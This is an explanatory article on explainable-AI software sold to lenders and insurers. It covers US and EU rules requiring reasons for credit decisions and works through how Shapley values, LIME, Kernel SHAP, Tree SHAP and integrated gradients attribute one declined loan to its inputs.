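# Explainable-AI companies before mechanistic interpretability startups

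## Why lenders and insurers bought explanation software

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a set of methods for working out why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. From the late 2010s, companies including Fiddler, TruEra, Zest AI and Arthur sold these methods as software, mainly to lenders, insurers and other firms that answer to a regulator for what their models decide. Most of the explanations came from feature attribution, which scores each piece of input data by its share of the model's output. In the 2020s, newer companies such as Goodfire took up mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. The earlier companies grew out of a narrower problem. Lenders were still legally required to give reasons for their decisions, but they were replacing easily understood models with ones whose reasons nobody could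 read.

### From scorecards to boosted trees

For decades consumer lenders judged applications with a scorecard. The lender awards points for each input variable, meaning one item of data about the applicant such as income or missed payments, adds up the points and compares the total with a pass mark. Statisticians usually derive the points from a linear model, in which every input variable $x_i$ has one fixed coefficient $b_i$:

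$S = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_nx_n$

With fixed coefficients, finding reasons is a matter of subtraction. If $\bar{x}_i$ is the average value of a variable in some reference group, that variable cost the applicant $b_i(\bar{x}_i - x_i)$ points compared with the group. The costs add up exactly to the gap between the applicant's total and the group's average total. Here is an invented applicant who scores 75 where the pass mark is 100:

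| Input variable | Applicant's points | Average of applicants who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 45 | 60 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 15 | 30 | 32 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 27 | 33 |
| Total | 75 | 102 | 125 |

The largest shortfall is in the share of the credit limit in use (15 points) when the lender compares the applicant with those who just passed, and in payment history (20 points) when it compares the applicant with all applicants. Both calculations are correct, but they use different baselines, meaning the reference applicant or group against which the lender measures.

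A boosted-tree model has no such coefficients. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions (is the applicant using more than 60% of their credit limit? have they missed a payment this year?) that ends in a number. One small tree predicts badly, so gradient boosting builds hundreds, fitting each new tree to the errors that remain after adding up the earlier ones. The score is the sum of the numbers from all the trees. A neural network computes a score by passing weighted sums of the inputs through layers of simple nonlinear functions, with thousands or millions of weights set during training.

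Both kinds of model can represent interactions between inputs. For example, heavy use of a credit limit may be a bad sign in someone with two years of credit history and mean very little in someone with twenty. Much of the hoped-for accuracy comes from patterns like this, which also make the reasons for a score hard to read. The credit-limit variable might appear in 150 trees out of 400, with a different threshold each time and after different conditions, so the points it takes off one applicant's score depend on everything else in that applicant's file. The lender can print out every tree but still has no obvious way to divide the total among the inputs.

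*A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* (Hall, Cox, Dickerson and colleagues, 2021) reports that lenders wanted the new models because they expected faster and more accurate decisions. Several of its authors worked for firms in this market, including the software company H2O.ai and the lender Discover. The paper also reports a serious objection from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who has argued that on tabular data, the kind most lending models use, opaque models are probably no more accurate than models built to be readable from the start. One such readable model is a boosted-tree model constrained so that its score can move in only one direction as a given input rises. A lender could therefore buy software to explain an opaque model after the fact or buy a constrained model that needed less explaining, and vendors emerged to sell both.

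DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded some of the research behind these products. It announced its Explainable AI programme in 2016 and paid teams of researchers from 2017 to 2021. The programme aimed to produce models that people could understand better without much loss of accuracy, and explanations that would help users understand AI systems, trust them to the right degree and manage them. Teams had to build an interface for their explanations and test on human subjects whether it helped. The example users were an analyst sifting images and video and an operator in charge of an autonomous system. The programme made the abbreviation XAI common, but DARPA measured success by users' understanding, while a lender needed a few short phrases, correct for one applicant, in a letter with a legal deadline.

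### The letter to a declined applicant

That letter is the adverse action notice, the statement of reasons that US law requires a lender to give a declined applicant. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, which bans discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, which implements it. The lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either give the specific, principal reasons for the denial or tell the applicant how to obtain them. In *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, America's Credit Unions reminds the lenders it represents that it is not enough to say the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

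The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for Regulation B, gives the details in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons a lender gives must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal factor, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant wouldn't see how it relates to repayment. But the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason instead of the more informative "too short a period of residence". There is no fixed number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

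Lenders often combine a model's score with other steps, such as a human review or a rule that rejects anyone with a past bankruptcy. The reasons given for a rejection then have to come from the step that the applicant failed. If the bankruptcy rule decided the case, even an accurate explanation of the scoring model would give the wrong reasons.

The law does not require a particular method of explanation. The CFPB describes two acceptable methods, which are the two subtractions in the table above. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The lender can also use any other method that produces "substantially similar" results.

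The CFPB's two methods are enough for a scorecard but not for boosted trees, because both need a separate score for each factor, which a boosted-tree model doesn't provide. Feature attribution constructs these scores, most often with Shapley values, which give each input variable its average contribution over all orders in which the variables can be added. Hall and colleagues judged the CFPB's methods to be broadly in line with good Shapley-value explanations, and with counterfactual ones, which look for a change in the applicant's data that would have reversed the decision. But they had a stake in the answer, and their commentary contains no test of what counts as substantially similar. The standard is loose in any case, since the two approved methods give different top reasons for the invented applicant.

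The same paper warns that two similar models, or one model before and after it is updated with new data, can yield different explanations for the same person. If a lender gives an applicant one reason in March and another in June, with nothing changed in the file, it may have to defend both.

A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), applies when a decision rests wholly or partly on a consumer report, such as a credit bureau's file. Its notice duties reach further than ECOA's. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) notes that they bind anyone who takes adverse action based on such a report, including insurers, landlords and employers. A lender that used a credit score must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them. The statute defines key factors as the reasons that hurt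 the individual's score, listed in order of their effect on it. This is close to a specification for a ranked attribution, although the law again leaves the method open. Complying with the FCRA does not satisfy the ECOA duty, because the factors that lowered a bureau's score are not necessarily the lender's own reasons for denying credit.

### Withdrawn guidance and surviving duties

In the early 2020s the CFPB explicitly applied these duties to machine learning. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed whether lenders still owed specific reasons when their algorithms prevented them from identifying any. ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022), published the same day as the circular, reported that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that leaves it unable to provide specific and accurate reasons. This gave vendors of explanation software a strong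 selling point.

Under the September 2023 circular, lenders could not simply tick the closest item on the checklist of common reasons in the government's sample forms. If a model turned someone down because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be enough. If a lender cut a credit line because of where a customer shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender should tell the customer what kind of shop or purchase had mattered.

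Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, in a batch of 67 documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The agency described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, but the agency should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. Diane Thompson of the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, replied that the underlying law had not changed and that companies that broke it still risked private lawsuits.

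The lawyers are right that lenders still have a duty to give reasons. The CFPB stated in its 2023 circular that such documents impose no legal requirements on outside parties, and nearly everything in the circular restated rules that remain in force. The statute requires a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B requires the principal ones, and its commentary ties them to the factors the lender scored. The warning against ticking the closest item on the form, which the circular quoted, is in an appendix to the regulation, so it still applies. However, no federal regulator now has a published intention to enforce these rules for complex models, and lenders have lost the circular's worked examples.

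The CFPB amended other parts of Regulation B in 2026. A final rule of 22 April changed three sets of provisions, effective 21 July, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. The rule removed liability for disparate impact, which arises when a neutral policy falls more heavily on a protected group without adequate business justification. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* still lists adverse action notices among the regulation's topics. A separate rule of 1 May dropped denial reasons from the data that small-business lenders must report to the government, which is a different obligation from telling the applicant.

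The disparate-impact change still matters to vendors. Hall and colleagues described how lenders can use attribution to find which input variables widen the gap in outcomes between groups, then search for a model that predicts as well and discriminates less. Federal credit rules now give lenders less reason to pay for that search. SolasAI, a vendor whose staff included one of those authors, is a plaintiff in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which challenges the April rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers also sued in federal court on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, NCLC, 2026).

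### Guidance on banks' models

Banks also have to satisfy more technical readers, namely their own validators and the examiners who supervise them. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2011), usually cited as SR 11-7. Model risk management is a bank's set of procedures for testing, documenting and controlling the models it relies on. According to the OCC's (2011) summary, validation had three parts: checking whether the model's design makes sense for its purpose (conceptual soundness), whether the model still behaves as it should (ongoing monitoring), and whether its predictions came true (outcomes analysis).

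SR 11-7 was a response to the years before 2008, when banks trusted models that badly underestimated how losses would move together. Although it was not about explaining decisions to customers, a validator who has to judge the conceptual soundness of a model made of 400 trees needs some picture of how the trees work together, and explanation software could supply one. Hall and colleagues noted that explanations of a whole model went into governance files, while explanations of single decisions went into notices.

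On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with looser guidance, SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It contains no enforceable standards, and the regulators promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unlawful or unsafe practice that results from poor control of models. They excluded generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-moving. In its companion bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also rescinded a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models and said that a request for information on how banks use AI would follow.

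The guidance still covers AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so ordinary credit models remain in scope, including boosted trees and neural networks. The regulators write that for some models, "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models may be a more practical way to check soundness than studying the theory behind the design. Explanation tools are therefore optional. Banks should also seek to understand the models they buy from vendors and keep checking their results, even where the vendor withholds code or data. That advice gives companies whose product was itself a model a reason to supply documentation with it.

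It is unclear whether the softer wording changes what examiners ask. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion column in American Banker, predicts that examiners will still want to see how a bank tests and challenges its generative and agentic systems, whether or not they have a text to cite. That prediction does not fit easily with the agencies' promise.

### Insurers

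American insurers are regulated mainly by the states. An insurer that charges more or refuses cover because of a consumer report must give the customer an FCRA notice, but ECOA's duty to give reasons applies only to creditors. Newer pressure has come from state insurance departments, which coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. It takes effect only in states that issue it, and roughly half had done so by the end of 2025. Under the bulletin, existing laws against unfair practices cover decisions that an insurer makes with AI, and the insurer should keep a written programme for governing and testing its systems, including those it buys. The list of things to assess where appropriate includes interpretability and model drift, but no explanation method.

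Colorado went further with a 2021 law that forbids insurers from using outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate. The state's insurance division applied a governance regulation to life insurers in November 2023 and extended it to private car and health insurers in October 2025. Insurers must keep an inventory of these data and models and document how they test them. They must also have a process for answering consumers' questions that gives people enough information to act on an adverse decision. This last requirement serves much the same purpose as the notice lenders must send, but it is less detailed than Regulation B.

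### The European Union

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Lawyers disagreed for years about how much information this required. The Court of Justice ruled on the question on 27 February 2025, in a case about the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment.

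The court held that the customer could demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to the customer's data. Handing over a formula or an algorithm would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrets must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The judges suggested that a sufficient explanation might tell customers how far different data about them would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. They did not require companies to use one, but their suggestion points to a type of explanation more plainly than anything in the American rules on notices.

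The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a firm uses a high-risk AI system in a decision that significantly affects them. Under Article 86, the firm must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision if asked. High-risk uses include assessing individuals' creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the duties for these uses to 2 December 2027, according to a July 2026 article in The National Law Review. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its starting date is debatable. Because it covers only high-risk systems, it will probably have little practical effect before the later date.

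### Three jobs for a vendor

One of three ways a vendor could sell to companies subject to these rules was to write the reasons for them. The buyer was a compliance department, and the software had to give a few principal reasons for a single declined application in words the applicant could follow. Fidelity, or how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, mattered most because giving a plausible reason that the model did not use violates the law.

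The validator needs evidence about the whole model. This evidence shows which input variables drive the scores across a portfolio, in which direction, and whether that agrees with what experienced credit officers believe. The validator is an expert inside the firm who can ask for another chart and can accept an approximation if its limits are stated.

The team that runs the model also uses alarms for drift, a change over time in the model's inputs or outputs compared with an earlier period. Drift can occur when applicants change, a data supplier alters a format, or a recession begins. The team watches for drift because the model's errors can take a long time to appear, since a loan made today may take a year or more to go bad. Detecting drift doesn't require explaining any decision, but the team uses attribution afterwards to find out which input variable moved the scores.

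## How feature attribution explains one declined loan

Feature attribution gives each input variable separate points, which a boosted-tree model does not provide. It usually does this by running the model on many altered copies of the application and comparing the results. The best-known method uses mathematician Lloyd Shapley's 1953 solution for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In lending, the players are the input variables, and the winnings are the gap between the applicant's predicted risk and that of a baseline applicant.

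### Dividing 24 points of risk

Take an invented applicant with three marks against them: high card utilisation (U), meaning that they are using most of their credit limit, a missed payment (M), and a thin credit file (H), meaning few accounts and a short history. The baseline applicant has none of these problems, and the model predicts a 5% chance that they will default. For the declined applicant it predicts 29%, and the lender declines anyone above 15%. The software starts from the baseline application, swaps in the declined applicant's values in every combination, and runs the model each time:

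| Values taken from the declined applicant | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| U | 9% |
| M | 11% |
| H | 7% |
| U and M | 23% |
| U and H | 12% |
| M and H | 14% |
| U, M and H | 29% |

The three problems together add 24 percentage points. How much of that belongs to card utilisation? On its own it adds 4 points to the baseline risk, but it adds 12 if the missed payment is already there, because this model treats the pair as much worse than either problem alone. Both figures are correct, and neither has a better claim to be the effect of utilisation. Shapley's answer was to add the variables one at a time, in every possible order, and average what each one adds:

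| Order | U adds | M adds | H adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, M, H | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| U, H, M | 4 | 17 | 3 |
| M, U, H | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| M, H, U | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| H, U, M | 5 | 17 | 2 |
| H, M, U | 15 | 7 | 2 |
| Average | 9.17 | 11.17 | 3.67 |

Every row adds up to 24, so the averages do too. The missed payment comes first, then card utilisation, then the thin file.

For a set $N$ of $n$ variables, write $v(S)$ for the model's output when the variables in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The Shapley value of variable $i$ is

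$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$

The term in square brackets is what variable $i$ adds to the combination $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the variables in $S$ come before $i$. For example, card utilisation comes first in two of the six orders, so its solo effect of 4 points has a weight of one third.

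Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, list four conditions, or axioms, that only the Shapley value satisfies together. Both authors worked at Fiddler, one of the vendors. In terms of the loan, the axioms are:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the whole gap, here 24 points.
- Symmetry: two variables that add the same amount to every combination get the same score.
- Dummy: a variable that adds nothing to any combination gets zero.
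- Linearity: if a model is the sum of two smaller models, its scores are the sums of theirs.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) reached the same formula from a slightly different list of conditions. One of them, consistency, says that a variable's score must not fall if the model changes so that the variable adds at least as much as before to every combination of other variables. Lundberg and Lee named their version SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations.

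These properties are close to ideal for a compliance department. But the axioms apply to a table of risks that has already been filled in, and they don't determine whose application should go in its top row.

### The same applicant against another baseline

Suppose the lender instead compares the declined applicant with an approved one who had also missed a payment and whose predicted risk was 11%. Swapping the missed-payment variable changes nothing, so it scores zero. The gap in predicted risk is now 18 points. Card utilisation adds 12 points if it goes in before the thin file and 15 if it goes in after, for an average of 13.5. The thin file adds 6 points if it goes in after card utilisation and 3 if it goes in before, for an average of 4.5.

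| Input variable | Baseline with no problems (5%) | Baseline with a missed payment (11%) |
|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation (U) | 9.17 | 13.5 |
| Missed payment (M) | 11.17 | 0 |
| Thin file (H) | 3.67 | 4.5 |
| Total | 24 | 18 |

Although the model and the applicant are the same, the first reason on the notice changes from the missed payment to card utilisation, and the missed payment no longer appears.

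*The Explanation Game* is mainly about this dependence. Merrick and Taly argue that an attribution always explains why a model gave one score rather than others, so whoever wants the explanation should choose the comparison deliberately instead of accepting the software's default. They tested this on a boosted-tree model trained to predict default using data from the lender Lending Club. With the threshold set to accept 15% of applications, the model rejected a high-income borrower whose predicted risk was 0.28. When the borrower was compared with all applicants, recently opened accounts received an attribution of 0.10, an address variable received 0.03, and credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received 0.00. When the borrower was compared only with accepted applicants, recently opened accounts still ranked first, at 0.11, but credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio now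 received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The model would have rejected most of the full applicant pool at that threshold, so it isn't surprising that comparing the borrower with all applicants hid some of the borrower's weak points.

Averaging scores over a pool of baseline applicants can also mislead. Merrick and Taly proved that, for methods that fill in missing values without regard to the applicant's own values, a score measured against a pool is the average of the scores measured against each member. In a model of hourly bicycle hire, the hour of the day had an average score of only 3 rentals, on a prediction of 210, because large positive and negative scores cancelled out. It had the largest score of any variable, ignoring sign, in over 60% of the individual comparisons.

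In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) measured how often the choice of baseline changes the leading reason. They simulated credit-bureau records, trained a boosted-tree model on them and compared each declined applicant with 50 approved ones whose predicted risk lay just below the cut-off. They either drew the 50 at random from that band or picked the 50 most similar to the declined applicant, measuring similarity by how often the model's trees sorted both people into the same final group. Switching between these two methods changed the leading reason for 32% of declined applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula behind the simulated data changed it for about 7%.

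Their most pronounced case closely resembles the invented one. The applicant had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of their card limit. Scores are in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$ for a default risk $p$, the scale on which most credit models add up their terms. Compared with the random 50, late payments scored 1.87, which exceeds the total gap of 1.76 because other variables partly offset it. Card debt scored −0.07, slightly in the applicant's favour. The similar 50 all had late payments too. Compared with them, card debt had the highest score, 1.14, and late payments fell to 0.61.

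In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) at the bank Wells Fargo report that lenders commonly use a baseline profile with near-maximum values on every variable. They suggest that a percentile such as the median would be more reasonable. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue for a baseline close to the approval line, because a notice explains why the lender declined someone instead of approving them. One of the CFPB's two example methods uses such a baseline, drawn from applicants at or just above the pass mark.

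That is probably the best advice available for notices, but a third of the leading reasons still changed when Sudjianto and Burakov used two pools that both lay just on the approved side of the cutoff.

### Sampling, LIME, Kernel SHAP and Tree SHAP

With $n$ variables, the model has to run $2^n$ times for each baseline applicant, which means eight runs for three variables, 1,024 for ten and about a million for twenty. Nair and colleagues regard twenty variables as roughly the practical limit. Computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, as *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes, so nobody expects a shortcut that works for every model. Vendors' software therefore either estimates the sum or takes advantage of the model's structure.

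Sundararajan and Najmi's *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes the Shapley value as the average amount a variable adds when the variables join in random order. The simplest estimate approximates this by averaging over a random sample of a few hundred orders instead of all of them. Baseline applicants can be sampled in the same way. Sampling introduces random error, which most software of the time did not report. In the bicycle model, Merrick and Taly found that with 100 baseline cases, the 95% confidence interval for the hour of the day's attribution ran from −36 to 15, so even the sign was unknown. With the full test set, the interval shrank to between 0.0 and 5.1. The standard Kernel SHAP software nevertheless warned users who supplied more than 100 baseline cases.

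Another approach fits a simple model to the complicated one. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes altered copies of the application, runs the model on each, gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original, and fits a linear model to the results. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. Lundberg and Lee write the task as

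$\xi = \arg\min_{g}\; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$

Here $f$ is the lender's model and $g$ is the simple one. $L$ is the squared error between them, weighted by closeness $\pi_x$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty that keeps $g$ short.

In the invented loan example, the coefficients change with the choice of weights. Suppose a linear model is fitted to the eight risks in the first table, with no penalty and with a copy's weight halved for each variable at its baseline value. The coefficients are about 10.9 for card utilisation, 12.9 for the missed payment and 4.2 for the thin file. They add up to 28 instead of 24, and the fitted model predicts a risk of 27.4% for the applicant, compared with 29% from the lender's model. With equal weights, the coefficients are 9, 11 and 3.5. Nothing in LIME identifies either set of weights as correct. Nair and colleagues raise the more basic objection that, in lending,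 a declined applicant and an approved baseline may be so far apart that no straight line fits well between them.

Kernel SHAP is Lundberg and Lee's repair. They found the one set of weights for which a linear fit returns the Shapley values. A combination $S$, other than the empty and the full one, gets the weight

$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$

The two excluded combinations get infinite weight, so the fit must pass exactly through the baseline's risk and the applicant's. In the invented loan, the other six combinations each have weight 1/3, and the fit returns 9.17, 11.17 and 3.67. With ten variables, a combination containing one of the applicant's values has 70 times the weight of a combination containing five. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats Kernel SHAP as another case of fitting a simple function to a model around a chosen point.

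In practice the software runs the model on a sample of combinations and fits the regression to the results. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that, for non-linear models, regression estimated the values much more accurately than averaging over sampled orders. One test model was a decision tree that used only 3 of 100 variables.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee added Tree SHAP in 2018 for models made of decision trees, including the boosted trees that lenders favour. A single tree contains few tests, so the algorithm can track all the combinations of variables at once as it works down the branches. When a test uses a variable that isn't in the combination, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. It then adds the scores from all the trees, as the linearity axiom allows. It uses no random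 sampling, so the same application always gets the same scores.

For boosted-tree models, these scores are normally in log-odds because the trees' outputs add up to log-odds. The invented applicant's original scores would then be 0.96 for the missed payment, 0.76 for card utilisation and 0.32 for the thin file. The order is the same here, but it could change for other applicants.

### Variables the model never uses

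When the baseline is a whole population, the software has to decide what values to give the variables that are not yet in the combination. It can draw them from the population at large, regardless of the applicant's values already in place, which breaks the correlations among inputs. Or it can draw them only from people who share those values, which keeps the correlations. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the correlation-keeping way, with

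$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$

This is the model's average output among people who match the applicant on the variables in $S$. But to make the calculation feasible, Kernel SHAP assumes the inputs are independent, in effect ignoring their correlations. Two products that both advertise "SHAP values" may therefore compute different things.

Merrick and Taly show the difference with a toy hiring model for a removals company. Its two inputs are whether an applicant is male and whether they are good at lifting. The model ignores lifting and recommends every man. In the invented population, 90% of applicants are men, and all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, the model's output is 1 and the average is 0.9, which leaves 0.1 to divide between the inputs. A method that breaks the correlation between them assigns all of it to sex. If the method keeps the correlation, each input gets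 0.05, because being good at lifting implies being a man, and a model that selects only on sex appears to be half based on ability. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) reports the same effect in a linear model, where a variable with a coefficient of zero received as much credit as the correlated variable the model used.

There is still a serious case for keeping correlations. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as the standard choice, and *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) cites an argument that it is the only approach consistent with the axioms of probability. Breaking correlations also creates impossible combinations of values. If the software swaps balance, limit and utilisation separately, it can give the model a record with a $9,000 balance, a $10,000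 limit and 10% utilisation. The model had no such record in its training data, so its output may be worthless. But keeping the correlations requires estimating how all the inputs vary together, which introduces its own errors. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists a third option, drawing the missing values from a causal model of the inputs, but few lenders are likely to have such a model.

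The case for breaking correlations is much stronger for an adverse action notice. The law requires the reasons to be factors the lender's system actually scored, and a method that can attribute a decision to a variable the model doesn't use can put a false reason in the notice. Keeping correlations is more useful inside the bank, where a validator may want to know whether scores track a characteristic, such as sex, that the model never receives.

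Tree SHAP falls in between. Merrick and Taly class it with the methods that keep correlations, and its branch shares carry some information about which values occur together. But a variable that appears in none of the trees can't affect the route through them, so it still scores zero.

### Integrated gradients and saliency maps

For neural networks there is another way to fill in the ground between the baseline and the applicant. A network's output changes smoothly with its inputs, so software can calculate its gradient, meaning the slope of the output with respect to each input. Integrated gradients moves from the baseline $x'$ to the applicant $x$ in a straight line, changing all the inputs together, and adds up each input's slope along the way:

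$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$

The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, as Shapley values do. The software approximates the integral with a sum over a few dozen points on the line.

To try this on the invented loan, let $u$, $m$ and $h$ each run from 0 (the baseline's value) to 1 (the applicant's). The simplest smooth formula that matches all eight risks in the first table is

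$f = 5 + 4u + 6m + 2h + 8um + uh + mh + 2umh$

The term $8um$ is the extra risk from combining high utilisation with a missed payment. The slope with respect to $u$ is $4 + 8m + h + 2mh$. On the straight line all three variables equal $t$, so the slope becomes $4 + 9t + 2t^2$, and its integral from 0 to 1 is $4 + 4.5 + 0.67 = 9.17$. This equals the Shapley value, and the other two variables match as well, because the formula is linear in each variable when the others are held fixed. A real network is not, so integrated gradients and Shapley values will usually differ. Integrated gradients doesn't work on boosted trees, because their output changes in steps and the slope is zero almost everywhere.

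A saliency map uses only the slopes at the input itself. At the declined applicant's end of the line, the three slopes are 15, 17 and 6. They measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each variable. They add up to 38, so they do not divide the 24 points among the variables.

In an image the inputs are the pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. Suppose a network classifies a photograph as a dog. One backward pass, the same calculation that engineers use to train the network, gives the slope of the "dog" score $s$ with respect to every one of those values. The software ignores the signs, takes the largest of the three slopes at each pixel $p$, and displays the result as brightness:

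$B_p = \max_{c \in \{r,g,b\}} \left| \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_{p,c}} \right|$

A bright patch over the ears means that small changes to those pixels would move the score more than small changes elsewhere, not that the ears raised the score. If the network is already nearly certain, its output may have levelled off, and even the pixels that determined the result can have slopes close to zero.

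Integrated gradients avoids this by collecting slopes along a path from a baseline image, often an all-black one, but the choice of baseline then matters again. With a black baseline, a black pixel in the photograph scores zero because it does not differ from the baseline, even if the animal is a black dog. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* shows a similar problem in tables of data, where a baseline of all zeros can give counterintuitive scores because the meaning of zero is often arbitrary. LIME takes a coarser approach to images, dividing the picture into patches and replacing some of them with an average of their surroundings to see how the score changes. Laboratory experiments have shown that any of these maps can look convincing and still be a poor guide to the network.

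### From scores to reason codes

Nair and colleagues described how to turn a model's output into the reasons in a decline letter, and Wells Fargo later applied for a patent on the procedure. They simulated 50,000 card customers with ten input variables, trained a neural network to predict default, and set the cut-off at 25%. Their baseline was the 75th percentile of each variable, a profile with a predicted risk of 1.6%. They calculated Shapley values in log-odds for two declined applicants.

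Nair and colleagues grouped the variables before ranking them. Credit files contain several measures of the same thing, and an explanation that scores these separately divides their combined contribution. One of the declined applicants had a predicted risk of 86%. With each variable scored separately, three measures of overdue debt accounted for 31%, 29% and 17% of the gap, and the age of the applicant's credit history accounted for 27%. A letter listing the top two reasons would have mentioned overdue debt twice and left out credit age. With the ten variables combined into five groups, overdue debt accounted for 76% and credit age for 30%, with a small offset from balances, which counted in the applicant's favour.

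The software has to form the groups before it calculates the scores because, as Sudjianto and Burakov point out, a group's Shapley value is not in general the sum of its members' values. The difference was small in the Wells Fargo example, where the three overdue-debt variables' separate scores add up to 4.55 and their score as a group is 4.48. Grouping also makes the dispute over correlations less important. If the strongly correlated variables are all in one group, and the groups are only weakly related to each other, then methods that break correlations and methods that keep them give similar answers, according to *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*.

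Next the software ranks the groups and keeps the top few that raised the predicted risk, since a variable that helped the applicant can't be a reason for declining them. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) uses a looser rule in its instructions for a language model that turns scores into a written explanation. The model receives the three variables with the largest scores in absolute size, so one of them could be in the person's favour. The instructions include each score's direction, but a lender that copied this ranking into a notice could list a strength as a reason for denial.

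The last step is to look up reason codes in a table. Each code is a short label that the lender has linked in advance to a phrase for the letter, such as "proportion of balances to credit limits too high". For the invented applicant and the first baseline, the phrases would be something like "missed payment", "high use of available credit" and "limited credit history". People write this table, and they can introduce errors that aren't in the attribution. Sudjianto and Burakov note that a high score for a group made up of balance, limit and utilisation doesn't show whether the problem is a high balance or a low limit. Whoever writes the phrase has to pick one or be vague enough to cover both.

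### What a score of 9.17 means

If the software swaps the declined applicant's values into this baseline application one at a time, in every possible order, swapping in card utilisation raises this model's predicted default risk by an average of 9.17 percentage points. That average is card utilisation's score. A different model, baseline or way of filling in missing values would give a different score.

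The attribution describes the model's arithmetic and does not show that high card utilisation causes people to default. Someone who loses their job may run up card debt, miss a payment and later default, all because they have no salary. A score may also not reflect a general truth about borrowers. In Sudjianto and Burakov's example, the applicant with the overdue account had held credit for more than 24 years, yet the age of the file counted against them by 0.40 relative to the random baseline group, because the simulated risk formula deliberately treats newer files as safer when card utilisation is high. Sudjianto and Burakov warn that this is not evidence that a long credit history is generally bad.

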